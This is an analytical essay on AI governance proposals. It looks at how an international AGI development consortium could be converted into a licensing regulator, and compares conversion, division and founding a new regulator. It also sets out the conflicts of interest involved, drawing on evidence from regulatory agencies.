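# Converting an exclusive AGI developer into a global licensing and safety regulator

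## The consortium and the regulator it would become

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work that people can do. Some researchers want an international consortium to have the sole right to develop it. The consortium would train the most capable models, and its member states would stop everyone else from doing so. This monopoly could end in several ways. One is conversion, in which the member states let companies and other states develop AGI too, and the consortium becomes their regulator. It would license and inspect them and set their safety standards.

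If the converted regulator kept its in-house laboratory, the part of the consortium that trains models, it would be judging its own competitors. Closing the laboratory would avoid that conflict, but the regulator's staff might gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge other developers.

The proposals concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Nobody can measure what a model can do before training it, so the proposals usually apply their rules to models above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

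### A sole developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the plainest version of the monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They think testing a model after training, as some safety schemes do, is too late because its abilities can grow quickly during training. They want constant oversight with the power to abort a run midway, and conclude that oversight this close requires a single central facility and a moratorium on advanced development everywhere else.

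To enforce the moratorium, signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set amount of computation, and would verify one another's enforcement. The paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. States that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A footnote sketches two thresholds. National governments would require reports and regular audits above the lower one, and training would be illegal by default above the higher one. The paper proposes limiting computing power rather than data or algorithms because chips are physical and easy to detect. It acknowledges that the threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, because developers can then get the same capability from less computation.

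Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to match them with designs they could prove safe. They would then move slowly to more capable systems, pausing whenever they lacked proof of safety. Extreme security measures would include isolating computers from outside networks, non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty, and non-compete clauses that keep departing scientists out of similar projects. All member states would share the benefits, which are expected to come first as scientific results, such as in medicine, and later as income from general-purpose systems.

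According to the abstract, the consortium "can lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI", but the paper does not explain how the monopoly would give way to that regulation. It sets neither a date for allowing other developers in nor a safety test the consortium would have to pass first. Hausenloy and his co-authors foresee member states deploying the finished systems, but the consortium would keep the sole right to train them. The main adjustment they describe, lowering the threshold, would widen the monopoly. The non-compete clauses would also hinder the transition, since a newly licensed company could not hire the people who know the work best. The co-authors do acknowledge that they leave political feasibility and legislation aside.

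In the 2023 design, states do the policing and the consortium does the research, so the consortium would also have little experience of regulating anyone when it became a regulator.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, brings the two roles closer together. Only the consortium could build above a "moratorium threshold", again initially 10^24 FLOP. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", companies could train models if they gave a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction stayed acceptably low. The consortium would certify those regulators and keep the moratorium threshold up to date. Miotti does not propose converting the consortium into a regulator, but his scheme already includes the review that a conversion would need. In his terms, a conversion would raise or abolish the moratorium threshold, so that companies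 could do work previously reserved for the consortium, under review.

### A developer that also approves

The philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty fully combines the roles of developer and regulator. It appeared in January 2026 as an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He published them because a concrete plan is easier to criticise and because governments might one day want one quickly.

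His project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI (his examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models. Member states would promise to train no model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to verify that they were not giving the model the capability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The project would therefore both develop AGI and license other developers from its first day.

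MacAskill's threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the 2023 proposal, and a developer who wants to cross it needs permission rather than facing a ban. It is unclear how freely he expects the project to give that permission. His note also calls for members to agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, which suggests that approvals would be narrow exceptions. A conversion would then largely mean widening an exception that the treaty already contained.

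The United States would hold 52% of the votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, but major decisions would need two thirds. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes the choice of contractor, the release of models, enforcement and amendments to the treaty, but not the approval of a member's training run. On a literal reading, the United States could therefore grant or refuse another member's application on its own. Opening the field to everyone would presumably take an amendment, which the United States could block because the other members would hold only 48% of the votes. MacAskill accepts the American majority for the sake of political feasibility.

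Unlike the 2023 proposal, the draft sets interim terms, which definitive arrangements must replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill took the two-stage plan from Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose members signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts this history. The five-year deadline depends on what counts as AGI. MacAskill defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when an AI had met this definition.

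Forethought's companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, makes the case for a time limit. If AI progress became fast enough, the first AGI project might grow so powerful that it became a de facto world government. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better later, after more thought and with AGI's help. This is a reason to keep the first arrangement short, but it doesn't help decide what should follow. The draft treaty leaves the definitive arrangements open, and the negotiators could use the deadline to turn the project into a regulator or to renew its monopoly.

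### What the regulator would do all day

A converted regulator would set standards, issue licenses, conduct audits and enforce compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) separates this kind of work from building AI. It groups the development of frontier AI with research and distribution, and puts standards, compliance monitoring and the control of inputs such as chips in a second category. It assigns the two categories to different hypothetical bodies. The one that builds AI resembles, among other models, the Atomic Development Authority proposed in a 1946 plan for nuclear energy. The only mergers the paper suggests are between bodies on the research side.

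The four jobs are very different from building AI. For example, suppose a company in a member state applies to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times MacAskill's threshold.

The first job, before any application arrives, is to decide what a company must show. Applicants can't act on the phrase "meaningfully automate" until a standard turns it into a test, with a set of research tasks and a score that counts as too high. Miotti offers another possible criterion, that breaking through a model's restrictions should cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. He says such criteria are only illustrations, and that experts do not know how to show affirmatively that an advanced model is safe. A regulator that opened before researchers had solved this problem would have to choose between refusing everyone and accepting weaker evidence.

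Next the company applies for a licence, which would permit it, under conditions, to train or release a model that would otherwise be illegal. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes tiers of licence that depend on a model's capability. In the lowest tier a developer only notifies the regulator, and in the highest it must give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development starts. Developers would submit a safety case, a structured body of evidence that the risks are acceptable. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants independent national regulators to license frontier developers so that models are safe before, during and after development. The officials might grant the imagined company a licence that caps the training run at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, names the data centre, and requires a pause halfway through for tests and a second application before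 release. Unlike a laboratory planning the same run, the licensing officer should not consider whether the model is worth the money.

Once training begins, the regulator needs audits to check whether the company is keeping to its terms. An audit is an inspection of a developer's models, records, computers and practices against set requirements, and it includes estimating how much computation a training run used. If a data centre has 200,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, together they do 2 × 10^20. A run at the licensed limit of 3 × 10^27 FLOP should then take 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 174 days. If the records show that the chips worked on the model for 220 days, the company seems to have used about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, over a quarter more than its licence allows. There may be an innocent explanation, such as faulty chips or a restart after a crash, and an inspector has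 to know enough about training to recognise one.

Inspectors also need access to facilities. Ho and colleagues describe monitoring that ranges from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as inspections become more intrusive.

If the explanation is not innocent, the regulator has to enforce its terms. It might suspend the licence, fine the company or have the data centre halt the run. If the company's government protects it, the pressure has to fall on that government. MacAskill's draft would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

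None of these jobs produces a model, while the company's engineers spend those same months choosing data, repairing failures and trying to make the model more capable. For the auditor, a disappointing model that stayed within its licence is a good result. The two kinds of work share some knowledge, especially in writing the tests and reading the records, and this overlap is the best reason to think that a former developer might regulate well.

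Enforcing a moratorium also takes much less judgement than licensing. The enforcer only has to determine whether somebody has trained a model above the permitted limit, while a licensing officer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to grant a licence. An organisation could have enforced a ban well for years without making a decision of the second kind.

### Where things stand in late 2026

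No such consortium exists. Private companies build the frontier models, and three of the leading companies are planning a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Governments have moved towards international oversight, but not towards a joint monopoly. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. Two months earlier, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, had agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish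 global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes as a body for cooperation and governance.

No published text appears to set out the whole conversion either. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding extinction from AI, moves in phases from a 20-year halt on superintelligence to stable international institutions and then to AI under human control, but its executive summary does not describe a monopolist becoming a licensor. Other designs avoid the problem by separating the roles from the start. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assigns audits to an international agency and development to a US-led partnership.

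The idea therefore has to be assembled from several proposals. The sole right to build comes from the 2023 proposal, the approval of other developers' runs and the deadline come from MacAskill, and the licence tiers come from Aguirre. No one has yet described the transition from exclusive development to licensing. Someone would have to decide that others may now build, and what happens to the in-house laboratory when they do.

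## Choosing between conversion, division and a new regulator

When the member states let others build AGI, they have to decide who will regulate the newcomers. They could turn the whole consortium into a regulator and either keep its laboratory running or close it. They could divide the consortium into a regulator and a developer. Or they could leave it as a developer and found a new regulator.

A regulator could use the consortium's treaty powers, trained staff, computers, knowledge of how to make models safe, any system it has for inspecting data centres, and whatever trust it has earned from governments. The options differ in which of these they would pass on, and in how long the world would lack a working regulator, meaning one that can judge an application and then check that the licensee (the company or state holding the licence) keeps to the licence's terms. If the states keep the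 ban in force until the regulator is ready, the gap only prolongs the monopoly. If they lift it on a fixed date, companies could be training frontier models before anyone is competent to review them.

### Eight functions and four bodies

The two categories of work that Ho and colleagues distinguish contain eight functions. Four of them concern science and technology:

- supporting safety research
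- building consensus on opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- distributing access to it

The other four concern rules:

- setting safety standards
- helping countries put the standards into practice
- monitoring compliance, which includes audits and licences
- controlling inputs such as chips

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" outlines four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers, as CERN does for particle physics.

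A converted regulator that kept its laboratory would roughly combine the Governance Organization with the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues do not include this combination among the mergers they suggest, such as the "obvious pairing" of the Commission with the Safety Project, but they give no argument against it. They say the functions could be divided in several ways, do not claim their own grouping is best, and leave open whether the bodies should be new or grow out of existing ones.

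Some of their remarks favour keeping the two close. Safety research may go best near where developers build the models, because researchers then understand the systems they are trying to make safe. The Collaborative's own models might also help to monitor compliance with AI rules. A regulator without models would have to get that help from a developer, possibly one it was inspecting. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments so that safety researchers would not have to leave the companies' laboratories. That could work for a research project, but an inspector with a second job at a licensee would have a conflict of interest.

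The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an umbrella treaty with more detailed protocols, also separates regulation from research. It suggests one agency to set standards and monitor their implementation, and a laboratory for joint research. There could also be a scientific commission, a mechanism for settling disputes, and a council to make the key political decisions. If the council directed both the agency and the laboratory, the two would be separate bodies that answered to the same decision-makers.

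### An agency to regulate and a partnership to build

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, works out the separation in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The first of his four institutions is national regulation of frontier developers. The second, an International AI Agency, would harmonise the national rules and check compliance. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop exports of the most advanced chips to states the agency had not found compliant. The fourth, a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading companies, would train the frontier models.

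The agency would grow out of work that governments have already begun. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their methods, and governments would agree on risk thresholds at international summits. The agency would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then move on to remote monitoring of computers and eventually to inspections of data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also have a duty to promote the technology and share its benefits, which would give it a stake in the spread of AI even though it built none itself.

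The partnership would begin with a pilot training run and, if that went well, build a larger computing cluster every one to two years. Later it would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would have chip makers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, rather than ban those projects. The partnership could pass its trained models to licensed companies and public agencies in member countries, which would adapt them and sell access. The agency could oversee the partnership, the model transfers and the licensees.

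Unlike a conversion, this sequence leads towards a monopoly, but it would make it easier to open the market to competitors later. By the time the partnership was the only frontier developer, the agency could have had years of practice regulating developers, including the partnership. Governments could then admit competitors by letting chip makers sell to them again, and the agency could apply the standards it already used.

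The partnership and the agency would be less independent of each other than they look. Belfield expects the US government to be the main decision-maker in the partnership, with allies and companies consulted. He also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of the United States and its allies than to include China. Much the same governments would then run both the developer and the inspectors. He acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power, cutting the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

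### Convert the consortium and keep the laboratory

Conversion loses the least, because the regulator keeps the consortium's treaty powers, the people who have trained frontier models, the computers and the unpublished safety research. How useful these are depends on the consortium's design. The version that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have little regulatory capacity to pass on, because states and cloud companies would enforce its ban on other developers.

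Miotti's version would do much more. His consortium would set thresholds, certify regulators, and maintain an emergency system to detect dangerous development, raise the alarm, and halt a training run or withdraw a model. Regular drills would measure how long a halt takes and maintain contact with developers and computer suppliers. A converted regulator could use that system from its first day.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the laboratory might belong to a contractor, since the project hires companies to do the development. Keeping the laboratory could then mean renewing a contract with a company that also wants licences for its own models.

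A regulator that kept its laboratory would lose the appearance of impartiality, and perhaps its actual impartiality, because it would gain whenever it refused or delayed a rival. Keeping the laboratory at the frontier would also be very expensive. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier run in 2030 could use 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Member states would have to keep paying for new generations of chips, or the laboratory would have to earn the money by selling its models in competition with licensees.

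The gap could be short, perhaps months, if the consortium already had tests that an outside applicant could take. If it had only evaluated its own models, it would still have to write standards for other developers' models, and Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow.

The best argument for conversion is that ignorance in a regulator is more dangerous than bias. Outsiders can review a biased decision if they can see the evidence, but they may not be able to replace a team that has trained frontier models and knows how training goes wrong. If the first licences are also the riskiest, the states may want that team on the regulator's staff when the applications arrive.

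### Convert the consortium and close the laboratory

The regulator would still inherit the treaty powers, the inspection systems and, at first, most of the staff. It could use the laboratory's computers to test applicants' models. But these assets lose value quickly. Belfield notes that new chips can make the previous generation obsolete within years or even months, and Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. Engineers who joined to build AGI may not want to stay and read other people's safety cases.

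A regulator without a laboratory could still learn a lot from licensees. Ho and colleagues think researchers can develop evaluations and practise attacks on a model through an ordinary online interface. Research into a model's internal workings requires access to the model itself, though perhaps not the latest one. Their Safety Project would have to negotiate access with companies worried about trade secrets, whereas a licensing body could make it a condition of the licence.

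Closure would also end the consortium's research programme. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to develop safer designs, but they admit these may be less capable and less commercially attractive than the alternatives. They say unsafe systems would have the advantage in a competitive market. If the laboratory closed before its designs had caught up, companies might have little reason to continue the work unless the regulator required it.

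Some member states might feel cheated. They joined partly for a share in the consortium's discoveries and income, and in MacAskill's version members and companies would have bought equity in the project. They would probably want compensation, or at least a promise that licensees would share benefits in some other way. Their resentment could reduce the trust the regulator had inherited.

Legally, the gap could be as short as if the laboratory stayed open, though a wave of resignations would lengthen it in practice. This option is attractive because the organization would stop competing entirely without anyone having to found a new institution. The regulator would have no model of its own to protect and no reason to want a licensee's product to fail. Unlike most new regulators, it would also start with staff who had recently done the work they were judging.

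### Divide the consortium

Division, a form of structural separation, would put regulation and operation in different bodies, as the United States did when it split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s. The regulator would take the treaty powers and inspection systems, while the developer would take most of the models and computers. Both would need the same experts, especially those who design tests for dangerous capabilities and those who can explain a strange result halfway through a run.

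Secrecy would make the split harder. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's scientists to work in separate compartments, so that few of them know the whole system. A scientist who moved to the regulator might understand one part of training well and know little about the rest. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as an alternative to a single site. This kind of consortium would be easier to divide, since the regulator could take over a whole laboratory and its staff for testing.

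MacAskill proposes to encrypt the models and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that unlocking a model would require two thirds of the members to agree. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The states would also have to decide which of these controls the developer needed to run its business and which the regulator should hold for emergencies.

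Division would take longer than a simple conversion, but probably less time than building a regulator from nothing. The consortium could shorten the delay by separating the two groups' managers and budgets before its monopoly ended.

Supporters of division can say that it wastes the least while still removing the regulator's direct interest in the results. The regulator would start with real powers and some experienced staff. The public developer would survive, keep working on safer designs, and offer member states an alternative to buying from private companies. It would have to apply for licences like any other developer, though its former colleagues at the regulator might treat it differently.

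### Leave the consortium as a developer and found a new regulator

A new regulator would need its own legal authority, money, inspectors and tests, and it would have to win governments' trust. The consortium would lose its monopoly, but at first it would know far more about frontier AI than the officials supervising it. The states would also have to remove any power the consortium had to approve other developers' runs, because otherwise a company could satisfy the new regulator and still need permission from its largest rival.

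International institutions are often slow to start. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work on an AI treaty in 2019 by asking a committee whether one was feasible, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. A second committee drafted and negotiated the text. Ministers adopted it in May 2024, as reported in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Its impact still depends on ratification outside Europe, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*.

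Nuclear inspection took longer. The IAEA opened in 1957, and Belfield notes that its model agreement on inspections came 13 years later. Its early guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He expects his own proposed institutions to take "years or decades". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an objection in the literature that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

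A negotiation as long as the Council of Europe's would use up the five years that MacAskill's treaty allows after AGI before the regulator had hired any inspectors. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because AGI did not exist during the Council of Europe's negotiation. MacAskill argues that countries close to AGI would face a very different strategic situation, and that we should not assume they would behave as they do today.

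A new regulator would work best if states founded it while the monopoly still held. It could then practise by auditing the consortium, and there might be no gap in regulation when others began to build AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues regard an auditing body like the IAEA as a possible complement to their proposed consortium. A separate regulator could also attract states that had refused to join the consortium, and it could investigate the consortium's past mistakes without investigating itself.

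### Comparing the options

The entries in this table are judgements based on the proposals, because nobody has tried any of the options with AI. They assume that the states wait until the monopoly is about to end to choose.

| Option | Speed | Impartiality | Competence | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert and keep the laboratory | Fastest, if tests for outsiders exist | Weakest, because the regulator competes with applicants | Highest, as long as states pay for the laboratory | Highest, with building and licensing in one body |
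| Convert and close the laboratory | Fast in law, but resignations could cause delay | Strong, with no product to protect | High at first, then likely to decline | Moderate, with sole power to license but no new models |
| Divide into regulator and developer | Slower, because the states must allocate people and models | Fairly strong, though old loyalties may persist | Good if enough experts join the regulator | Lower, unless the same states control both bodies |
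| Found a new regulator | Slowest | Strongest in form, weaker if the developer's owners run it | Lowest at first | Divided in law, but the incumbent keeps its lead |

Of all the entries in the table, an early start would most improve the new regulator's speed and competence. The states could also combine options over time, for example by letting the consortium issue the first licences while a new agency recruited and trained its staff.

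Keeping the laboratory is easier to reverse than closing it. A regulator that keeps its laboratory can close it or split it off later, while reopening a closed one would mean buying current chips and rehiring people who had gone elsewhere. But some groups would have reasons to keep a working laboratory, including the staff whose careers depend on it and, in MacAskill's version, the states that receive its profits.

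## Finding the conflicts of interest

A converted regulator that kept its laboratory would have several conflicts of interest, situations in which a decision-maker gains or loses by a decision it ought to make impartially. The member states need a list of these conflicts before they choose remedies, because a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, separating the laboratory's accounts from the regulator's would not help when a scientist who approved a model five years ago must now judge whether it was dangerous.

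The states can start with the regulator's decisions on standards, licences, audits and enforcement. For each one, they can ask who inside the organisation, or above it, would benefit from which outcome. If nobody can name the decision and the favoured outcome, the worry is too vague to design anything around.

### Five conflicts

None of the proposals for a consortium contains such a list, so these five are inferences from their designs.

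The laboratory would earn revenue by selling access to its models, and every licensee would take some of its customers. As regulator, it would therefore lean towards refusing rivals or burdening them with expensive conditions, and towards approving its own models quickly. Delay is probably the form of bias to watch for, because the laboratory would have to give reasons for a refusal but not for a slow review.

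Member states' equity in the laboratory, which MacAskill's draft treaty allows for, is a separate problem because it affects the governments that control the regulator. As shareholders, they would prefer to open the market late, admit few competitors and be lenient when the laboratory broke the rules. Separating the regulator's departments would not help, since the same governments would control them all. But a state with a small shareholding and a strong AI company of its own might want that company licensed as soon as possible.

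The regulator would also have a reputation to protect, because during the monopoly the consortium would have assured governments that its models were safe. If an inspector later found a serious flaw in one of them, the people who gave the assurance would have a reason to play it down. This would bias audits and enforcement in favour of the consortium's old models. The bias could even help a rival whose model closely resembled one that the consortium had declared safe, because refusing it would cast doubt on the earlier decision. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation on US agencies that combine regulation with other work, describes a similar accusation against the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises banks. Critics argued in Congress in 2010, without having to prove it, that the Fed might be tempted to set monetary policy to protect struggling banks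 and hide its own mistakes.

The consortium's attachment to its own technical methods would bias its standards. Engineers who have spent years on one approach to safety know it best and will tend to write the rules around it. If the consortium had spent its monopoly looking for provably safe designs, as Hausenloy and colleagues want, it might then demand proofs from everybody, including a company with a different and perhaps better way of controlling its models. This could happen without any financial motive. The engineers might sincerely believe their strictness was justified, and they might be right, which makes the bias hard to identify. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby, had a more commercial version of the problem. It promoted offshore drilling while its technical committees wrote safety standards, and the national commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill judged it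 compromised, as ThinkProgress reported.

Finally, the regulator would see its competitors' secrets. To judge an application, it has to know how a company trains its model, on what data, with how many chips, and when it plans to release the result. A competitor would pay a great deal for this information. The regulator therefore has a reason to demand more of it than safety requires, and it could delay a review if the laboratory wanted to release something first. Even if nobody misuses the information, companies that expect their secrets to reach a rival will give the regulator as little as they can, and its inspectors will understand less.

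### An invented example of the bias

A small model shows how the revenue conflict works. All its numbers are invented. The public's gain from a model is its benefit minus its expected harm, and an impartial regulator would approve any model for which this is positive. The biased regulator adds the effect on its laboratory's profit, with a weight of 0.6:

score = benefit − expected harm + 0.6 × change in the laboratory's profit

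A rival applies to release a model with a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 60. The release would cost the laboratory 80 in lost profit. The public would gain 40, but the regulator's score is 40 − 48 = −8, so the regulator refuses.

Next the laboratory submits its own model, with a benefit of 20, an expected harm of 50 and a profit of 60. The public would lose 30, but the score is −30 + 36 = +6, so the regulator approves the model.

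The same bias therefore makes the regulator too strict with rivals and too lenient with itself. Someone who saw only its refusal to license a rival's model might take it for caution. Comparing that refusal with an approval of the laboratory's own model would reveal the pattern, but this is possible only if the laboratory's models go through the same review as everyone else's.

The benefit and harm in the example already cover everyone affected, including the laboratory's owners, so the extra term for the laboratory's profit counts the owners twice. This is true even if the profit is public money, which member states might give as a reason to count it.

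With these numbers, both mistakes disappear once the weight falls below 0.5. At 0.4, the rival's model scores +8 and the laboratory's scores −6, so the regulator decides both cases correctly despite its bias. In closer cases, a smaller weight can cause a mistake. If the rival's model offered the public a gain of only 10 and still caused the laboratory a loss of 80, the regulator would reject it at any weight above 0.125.

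The example also assumes that the regulator estimates harm honestly and only then lets profit influence its decision. A real official would be more likely to inflate the estimate. If the official recorded the expected harm of the rival's model as 110 instead of 60, the refusal would look correct to anyone who checked the arithmetic.

### How this differs from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people now diagnose capture too easily. They argue that anyone alleging it should say what the public interest was, in terms that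 could turn out to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' point of view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only proves that one interested observer predicted capture.

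A regulator with its own laboratory fits this theory awkwardly, because part of the regulated industry would be inside the regulator. If the laboratory's managers pressed their colleagues to hold up a rival's licence, that would look like the kind of capture Stigler described, but from within. Attachment to familiar methods could shut out just as many competitors, but it would not meet the test of intent. Outside companies could also capture the regulator, and they would push it to be lenient with them.

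Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave it worth having. They suspect that weak capture is common. The distinction matters here because a badly built AGI could do extreme harm, so a regulator that unfairly refused some good models might still be much better than none. Finding a conflict is therefore a reason to measure and reduce it before considering whether to abolish the regulator.

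### How regulators treat publicly owned facilities

There is good statistical evidence on whether regulators go easier on public bodies than on private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same US environmental laws. The air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants (346 publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (186 publicly owned) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013, and about 89% of these utilities were public.

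They expected public bodies to break the rules more often, partly because public managers need political support to spend money on compliance. They also expected regulators to punish public bodies less. The public that the regulator serves ultimately pays a public body's fine, and a threat to close the only water utility in town is not credible. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

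The results on compliance support the theory. Relative to the average, public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to be out of compliance and about 20% more likely to be on the list of serious violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more violations of testing and reporting rules. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution sample to every type of large facility, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

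The results on punishment are weaker. Among power plants and hospitals that had broken the rules, public ones were about 20% less likely to receive a financial penalty, a significant difference. They were only about 1% less likely to receive a sanction of any kind, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. Neither difference was significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result in favour of their theory because they had records for nearly every facility rather than a sample. That seems generous for an estimate with a p-value of 0.18.

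In the study, environmental regulators were more lenient towards public facilities, at least over fines, even though they did not own them. This weakens the case for dividing the consortium, because a separate regulator would still be fining a laboratory that its own member states paid for. The study doesn't show whether a regulator would be harsh towards its rivals, since the environmental regulators had none. Telephone prices in countries where the government both owned an operator and regulated its competitors would be better evidence on that question.

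### Agencies with several missions

Carrigan asks more broadly whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored 1,062 federal programmes on how well they met their goals. Carrigan averaged these scores by agency on a scale of 0 to 100. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017), and it was about 9.5 points after he adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings. Adjusting for political leanings mattered because George W. Bush's budget office gave higher scores to more conservative agencies.

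In Carrigan's figures, mixed agencies did badly at both of their jobs. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, which does not fit the usual explanation that a mixed agency neglects regulation in favour of its other job. Part of the reason both did badly seems to be confusion, since fewer of the staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals. The scores are better evidence about the competence of a regulator with two jobs than about its impartiality, because they measure whether programmes met their targets, and an agency could meet every target while treating applicants unfairly.

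His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. A month later the Interior Secretary announced that he would divide the agency into three. Graham and Reilly (2011), co-chairs of the national commission on the spill, agreed with the diagnosis. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, they told Congress that demand for lease revenue, along with industry pressure for quicker permits, had often pushed the agency to put revenue and permitting above safety. They wanted a more independent safety authority than the Secretary had created, because the new divisions still reported to the same official,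 according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

Carrigan, who later published a book of the same title (2017), doubts that collecting revenue made the agency lax about safety, though he does not deny that the conflict existed. The revenue division was based in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, and had its own computer systems. The offshore division did not pass on production data that would have helped the royalty auditors. Congress complained for years about poor royalty collection but rarely about safety. If the agency had been sacrificing safety for revenue, it should have collected revenue well.

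A simple shortage of money may have mattered. Over the 15 years to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% after inflation, and its regulatory programme lost 24%. Congress then let the division pay for some of its core work out of rents on offshore leases, and critics objected. Carrigan replies that these rents came only from tracts that were not yet producing oil, and that Congress fixed the amount in advance anyway. Any wish to protect the rents would have given the division a reason to delay drilling permits, the opposite of what the critics claimed.

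He takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously, because both jobs belonged to the offshore division and their staff worked closely together. Even so, he thinks politics strongly influenced which job came first. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public wanted more domestic oil. There had also been a good reason to combine the two jobs, because the two agencies that shared the work before 1982 had duplicated some tasks and overlooked others.

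Graham and Reilly also blame a chronic shortage of money and technical expertise. Investigators had found that some of the agency's staff accepted meals, trips and sports tickets from oil companies, but the commission's chief counsel, quoted on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

The Minerals Management Service, which never drilled for oil itself, had reasons to want every company to produce more, so any bias would have been towards leniency for all of them. A converted regulator with a laboratory would instead have a reason to hold its licensees back. The comparison works better for political pressure. If the member states wanted AGI quickly, they could push the regulator into approving dangerous models even after removing every conflict on the list.

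### Which conflicts would survive the laboratory

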